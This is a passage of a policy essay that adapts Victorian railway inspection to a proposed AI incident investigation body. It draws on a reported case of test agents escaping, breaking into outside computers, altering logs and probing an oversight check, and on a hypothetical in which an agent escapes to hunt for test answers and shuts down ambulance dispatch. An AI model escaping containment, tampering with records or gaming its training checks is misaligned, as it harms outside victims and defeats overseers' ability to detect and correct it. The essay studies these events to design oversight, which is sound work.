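Injured Victorian workers had no right to sue. Near misses with AI leave a different gap, because nobody has been injured. Even Weil's proposal needs a patient or another victim to bring the first claim. If a developer's staff stop an agent just before it disables a hospital, the risk may have been enormous, but there is no compensation to add punitive damages to.

A person in danger can sometimes go to court before any harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could sue in advance because she knew who threatened her and how,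 which the possible victims of an escaped agent usually don't know.

A state can sue a company for penalties or an order to change its behaviour even if nobody has suffered a measurable loss. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, mainly accusing it of making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits also cite the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa's includes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. To bring such a suit, however, an attorney general must first hear about the incident. Attorneys general also have many other companies to pursue.

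Four non-profit groups tried a private version of this approach in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not for damages. It cites reports that several developers were investigating attacks and similar losses of control, first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands. Its examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

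If those numbers are right, warning shots may be common enough for Weil's method to work in principle. But most of these events probably caused too little loss for anyone to bring a claim, so few would produce punitive damages. The non-profits have a related difficulty, because California's unfair competition law requires private claimants to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff and resources to respond to a threat, so the non-profits may meet it. The judge would then have to decide what safe testing requires, relying largely on evidence from the companies and from experts the two sides hired.

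## Applying the railway model of investigation to an AI incident body

An incident body investigates why incidents happened and publishes what would prevent them. The Railway Inspectorate worked as one from 1871, when inspectors gained the right to question staff and the Board of Trade had to publish their findings. A legislature could give an AI incident body most of the same powers, but would find it harder to supply some conditions that the Victorians took for granted, such as physical wreckage, which cannot be edited like a digital record.

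### Compulsory notice

Companies reported railway crashes fairly reliably because other people usually noticed them too. A collision left wreckage and injured passengers, and often led to an inquest. The Board missed the 1845 derailment near Bridgewater, which injured no passengers.

Many AI failures are like the one at Bridgewater. The break-in at Hugging Face began on about 9 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents attacked an outside company, because the public would not otherwise know about OpenAI's internal failures. Outsiders can also learn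 about failures from METR, which in May described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but it relied on information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had chosen to supply.

Compulsory notice can carry over to AI if the law names events that are hard to dispute. The 1871 Act named collisions and derailments of passenger trains. An AI law could name an agent leaving its test environment, using a password nobody gave it, altering its own logs or entering another organisation's computers. These triggers would cover serious incidents during training and testing that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe, a gap in American policy that Whitford (2026) identified in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*. The law would also need to require developers to monitor their agents.

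The law should provide for reports from more than one party. If a train belonging to one company had an accident on another company's line, the *Regulation of Railways Act* of 1871 required both companies to send notice. The developer of an AI agent and the business using it could both have the same duty. Victims should be able to report too. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife, where at least ten other reporting systems supplemented the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. For AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting incident reports from the public.

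### Entry, summons and records

A railway inspector could go to the line and examine a broken rail. The evidence in an AI incident is in logs, training data and the model itself, so a right to enter a developer's offices must include a right to use its computers.

Under METR's July proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. A deeper inquiry might remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, though this could be very expensive for a large model. METR's own investigators could not run the main model in the Hugging Face incident. A reader commenting on the forum version of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praises their work but blames OpenAI for restrictive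 terms, and suggests that legislation should impose "NTSB-level access" for incidents above a certain severity.

The power to summon witnesses needs almost no change, because it depends only on the witnesses being within reach of the law. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can already subpoena witnesses and evidence under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11*. The Senate's attempt to question OpenAI shows how much weaker a request is than a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 written questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Hawley told Liu, in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear at a hearing on 30 September.

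The largest difference between railway and AI investigations is how far the records can be trusted. A railway company might hide a signalman's hours, but a wrecked engine could not tamper with the evidence. An AI agent can sometimes change its own logs, and in the Hugging Face incident some agents disguised what they were doing. Developers' monitoring is also fallible. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the companies' systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities in each.

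Developers could write logs to a separate computer that their AI agents cannot access. Every hour, that computer could send the incident body a hash, a short code calculated from the records. Changing even one character in the records would produce a different hash, so investigators could later detect the change without having collected any customer's data in advance. The hash would not reveal actions missing from the logs or prove that an agent's written reasoning accurately explained its actions.

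Investigators could also use victims' records as a check. Hugging Face's own analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not control those records, but the agents had broken into some of the computers involved, so investigators would still have to test the records for tampering.

Some companies deliberately keep few records. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, a model's provider does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers, with exceptions that vary by provider. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memorandum to consider whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what people instructed and what the AI system did. The memorandum mentions zero data retention but creates no duty to keep records, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies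 can reconstruct what their AI*. An incident law would have to create that duty. For ordinary conversations, which may be very private, the law could allow companies to encrypt the records and keep them only briefly. Agents that can act on outside systems pose more danger and justify fuller records.

### Technical staff without company ties

The Board of Trade could exclude recent railway employees because the army had its own trained engineers. Governments have some AI specialists, but most people who have helped train a frontier model work for a developer or recently did. A rule as strict as the 1840 one would exclude many of the best candidates.

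The body could nevertheless be small, because there are few companies to investigate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Britain managed with three or four railway inspectors, but an AI body would need enough money to attract people who already understand the systems. It would compete for them with the developers and with METR, which secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

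American aviation law has a more practical conflict rule than the 1840 Act. Public members of a special board of inquiry must have relevant training and experience but may not have a financial interest in an aviation enterprise involved in the accident. An AI body could exclude anyone with shares in the developer under investigation or in its rivals, which might gain from a damaging report. It should also restrict later employment, which the 1840 Act did not do.

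Investigators will need AI to read the evidence, as METR's investigators did. They should use models from more than one developer, and preferably none from the company they are investigating.

### Mandatory publication

The Board could publish a railway report in full because the details helped other companies and were of almost no use to anyone who wanted to cause a crash. A report on an AI agent, however, may describe a flaw that attackers can use the same day. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability in software that handles program packages. A report may also reveal training methods that a developer spent heavily to discover.

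Many important findings carry neither risk. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR's investigators concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to learn how to evade a check on the agents' answers that OpenAI never ran. Other developers can learn from this finding that agents may attack a safeguard they only suspect exists, and it contains no instructions for breaking into a computer.

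The body could first publish a report without the dangerous details, then add them once engineers had repaired the flaw. Other developers could receive the details at once in confidence. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities, though Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Trade secrets may need longer protection, but if a trade secret caused the incident, the report should at least describe it in general terms.

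The body must make these decisions itself after hearing from the company. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public would be unlikely to see one that a company had vetoed.

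A body that holds such secrets will also attract thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Investigators should leave model weights on the developer's computers and examine them there.

### Models that cross borders

Nearly everything a British railway inspector needed was in Britain. But an AI agent might come from a Californian developer, run on a computer in Ireland and harm a company in Brazil, in which case no single country could compel all the witnesses to testify.

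Aviation offers a partial model for investigating incidents that involve more than one country. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and others with a direct interest, such as the country that built the plane, can send an accredited representative to take part. The NTSB has reported supporting more than 200 foreign investigations in this way. For AI, the developer's country would need to lead, because the developer usually holds the model and most of the records, whereas the wreckage of a plane is at the crash site. The victim's country could send a representative with access to the evidence, so that the developer's government could not quietly play down the incident.

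An AI incident body based on the railway model depends on governments being willing to cooperate. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen. None was adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself. Investigators also have little control over a model downloaded to a private computer. No feature of the railway system solves either problem.

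### Public returns and a power to compel

The signalling returns of 1873 worked because interlocked junctions were easy to count and inspectors had agreed on which ones qualified. AI developers publish a good deal about safety, but each uses its own terms. METR lists published safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Readers can compare these policies more easily than they can compare what the companies do.

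Some safeguards are concrete enough to count. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends restricting agents to a list of approved network addresses, giving them single-use computers and building ways to stop them quickly. A yearly return could state what share of a developer's agent tests met each recommendation and when staff last practised a shutdown. The return should cover the whole company, including its unreleased models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

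Independent auditors would have to check a sample, because a developer could improve its percentages by changing how it divides its tests. The advocacy group ARI likewise proposes minimum federal standards for developers' published safety frameworks, with independent assurance of compliance. Returns can be adapted to AI with these changes, but until researchers know which AI safeguards prevent the most harm, AI returns will be less informative than the railway returns on interlocking were.

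A reserve power to compel should meet a stricter condition and cover only measures that engineers have tested. By 1889 the Board knew from long experience what the block system and automatic brakes did. A regulator could now order developers to isolate a test from the internet, which is an equally definite measure, but it could not usefully order them to fit a device that makes a model honest, because no reliable one exists. The power should specify the result each measure must achieve, so that developers can improve the design.

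Britain took 49 years to move from inspecting railways to compelling them to adopt safety measures. Several generations of AI models would be replaced in that time. A legislature could avoid most of the delay by giving a regulator the power to compel changes before it is needed and letting the regulator use it quickly. Waiting for a new law after each disaster is slow even when investigators have done their work. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) described a revised House bill that would require three federal bodies to act in response to the Washington collision of January 2025. The NTSB complained that Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on a final bill.

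An order issued quickly could require a safeguard that is useless by the next year, or discourage a better one. Each order should expire after perhaps twelve months unless the regulator shows that it still works.

### Whether an investigator should be able to halt a system

Railway inspectors had no operational control, so the companies remained answerable for their trains and the inspectors could criticise decisions they had not made. Both are reasons for an AI incident body not to have operational control either. The main argument for an exception is that a faulty model, unlike a crashed train, may still be running in thousands of copies while investigators read its logs.

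*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, an August 2026 article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, argued that OpenAI's agents had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. An investigator may be the first outsider to understand such a danger, and would lose time if they had to persuade another office to act. The developer may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive training run.

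But an engineer who knows that a frank answer could shut down the company's main product has a strong reason to be less frank. If a shutdown proved needless or came too late, the investigators would also have to judge their own decision, much as Colonel Yolland did at the Tay Bridge inquiry. A shutdown can also cause harm, since a hospital may depend on the model, and halting it in a hurry may erase the memory that would explain the failure.

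These objections justify keeping the power from investigators, but not from everyone. The developer should have the first duty to stop a dangerous agent, because the developer can act within minutes. If it doesn't, a separate regulator should be able to order a suspension within hours, on the investigator's advice or its own information. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency authority, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as one of the Act's basic parts. A suspension should be as narrow as the danger allows, such as cutting off an agent's internet access while leaving the model available to answer questions. It should expire after a few days unless the regulator hears the company's case and renews it.

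The regulator needs enough staff to use the power. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed federal framework under which developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline. An emergency office with no weekend staff would have a similar weakness.

Courts are too slow to act in the first few days after an incident. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. According to Liu, the group sued on 29 September, more than two months after the break-in, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A court is better suited to hearing an appeal against a suspension.

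The investigator should still have one immediate power over the system, the power to forbid anyone from deleting or changing the evidence. If the regulator rejects an urgent recommendation to suspend a model, it should have to give written reasons and publish them once it is safe to do so.

### Candour and lawsuits

Suppose an AI agent under test gets through a gap in a developer's network filter, enters an ambulance service's computers and shuts down the dispatch system for three hours. A man dies waiting for an ambulance. In March an engineer had emailed a manager to warn about the gap, and the manager had postponed the repair. The engineer tells the incident body that the manager postponed it to keep the test on schedule. The man's widow then sues.

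| Rule | Effect on reporting | Effect on the widow | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can use everything | The engineer's lawyer advises saying little | She could quote the interview, if the engineer gave a frank one | Strong when the truth comes out, which may be less often |
| Courts can use nothing the body received | The engineer has the least to fear | She may lose the March email as well as the interview | Weak, because the company can shelter damaging records |
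| Courts can use underlying facts, but not statements to the body or its analysis | The engineer can speak more freely, though the email remains a danger | She can demand the email and logs, but must pay experts to explain them | Mostly preserved |

Letting courts use everything an investigation collects would give victims more evidence, but witnesses might then tell investigators less. For that reason, Wei and Heim suggest separate reporting systems for learning and for accountability. Barring all of that material from court would encourage a company to hand over every embarrassing document in the hope that it couldn't be used against the company. The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harm to put pressure on companies, with no blanket safe harbour, and full protection would remove much of that pressure.

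The split rule is the best of the three and resembles the American rule on NTSB reports. The law would have to provide that a document does not become secret merely because the company gave the investigating body a copy. It should also give the widow the factual chronology as soon as it is ready, because she might otherwise never learn that the March email exists.

Criminal law needs a separate provision because Americans can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. Investigators could compel the engineer to speak only if prosecutors could not use those answers against the engineer. The protection should not cover lies, and it should also stop the developer from dismissing the engineer for answering. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly proposes safe harbours for companies that take part in reporting and legal sanctions for deliberate or negligent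 misreporting.

Even the split rule would leave lawyers cautious, because a frank account can lead a claimant to the underlying evidence. Nobody yet knows how much more AI developers would disclose in return for protection, so there is good reason to follow GovAI in piloting safe harbours before making them permanent. A pilot could begin with near misses, where no victim would lose a claim. It could bar regulators from fining a developer on the basis of a prompt, complete report, while leaving them free to punish concealment. After two years, the incident body could compare how quickly companies reported, how many explained the cause, and how often investigators later found omissions. If the reports were no better, the legislature could let the protection lapse.

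### One incident from first notice to binding order

The ambulance case can show how the powers would work together. All deadlines in the table are proposals, and day 0 is the day the developer first has reason to suspect its agent.

| Stage | Proposed deadline | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Immediately | Developer, cloud provider and ambulance service |
| Give first notice | Within 24 hours | Developer; the ambulance service may also report |
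| Enter the premises | Within 48 hours of notice | Incident body |
| Complete the main interviews | Day 14 | Incident body |
| Warn other developers | Day 7, or sooner if the danger is urgent | Incident body |
| Publish interim facts and urgent recommendations | Day 30 | Incident body |
| Reply to urgent recommendations | Day 45 | Developer |
| Decide on a temporary order | Day 60 | Regulator |
| Publish the full report | Day 180 | Incident body |
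| Reply to the full report | Day 210 | Developer and others named |
| Decide on a further order | Day 240 | Regulator |

The ambulance service notices the failure first, traces the traffic to an address belonging to the developer, and calls the developer and the incident body. The developer stops the test and copies the agents' memory before shutting down their computers. In its notice, the developer states what it knows, which models were running and whether other copies are still active. It does not have to guess the cause or decide whether an outside attacker was responsible. The regulator is satisfied that no other copies have internet access, so it does not order a suspension.

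Inspectors arrive with authority to see every system that might hold relevant records. They compare the developer's logs with the hashes received before the incident and with the ambulance service's own records. One agent's log has an eleven-minute gap, which the ambulance service's records partly fill. The police are investigating the death separately and can interview the same people, but they need a court order to obtain statements made to the inspectors.

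The engineer describes the March warning, and the manager explains the decision to postpone the repair. An ambulance dispatcher explains why staff could not switch to the backup system, a problem the inspectors could never have found in the developer's records. The inspectors then run the model in a sealed copy of the test, with and without the gap in the filter. They run it many times because agents do not behave the same way every time, and a single run might miss what happened. When the gap is present, the agent often searches outside systems for the test's answers. When the gap is closed, in some runs the agent still looks for another way out, so repairing the filter would not remove the whole problem.

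By day 7, the body has sent other developers a confidential warning describing the gap and how to check for it. Three of them find the same gap. The public report on day 30 omits the technical details that could help an attacker, but states that an agent caused the failure and recommends that developers disconnect similar tests from the internet until they have checked their filters.

The developer accepts the recommendation on day 45. A rival refuses, saying that its tests need internet access and that its monitoring is good enough. The regulator hears the rival's case, finds that the rival has not tested its monitoring against a recent model, and orders it to disconnect the tests from the internet for up to twelve months or until it can show an equally effective safeguard. The rival can appeal to a court but must obey in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order.

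The full report takes longer because the inspectors are looking for a cause in the model's training. According to The Decoder, METR expects an investigation of this scope to take weeks or months. A six-month limit is demanding, since Britain's rail investigations now take nearly twelve months on average, but the body could publish its findings so far on day 180 and continue any unfinished experiments. Before publication, the developer has two weeks to correct facts and request redactions. The body decides on each request and lists the subjects of anything it removes.

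The report finds that training rewarded agents for finding answers but did not check how they found them. It recommends that the developer change the reward and test whether the new model still tries to escape, and that the ambulance service practise using its backup system. Both must reply by day 210, and either can refuse if it gives reasons. The developer agrees to change the reward but does not offer to test the result. The regulator has no proven training method to impose, so on day 240 it orders the developer to run the escape test before giving the new model internet access. The developer must report the results in its next yearly return, and an auditor repeats some of the tests.
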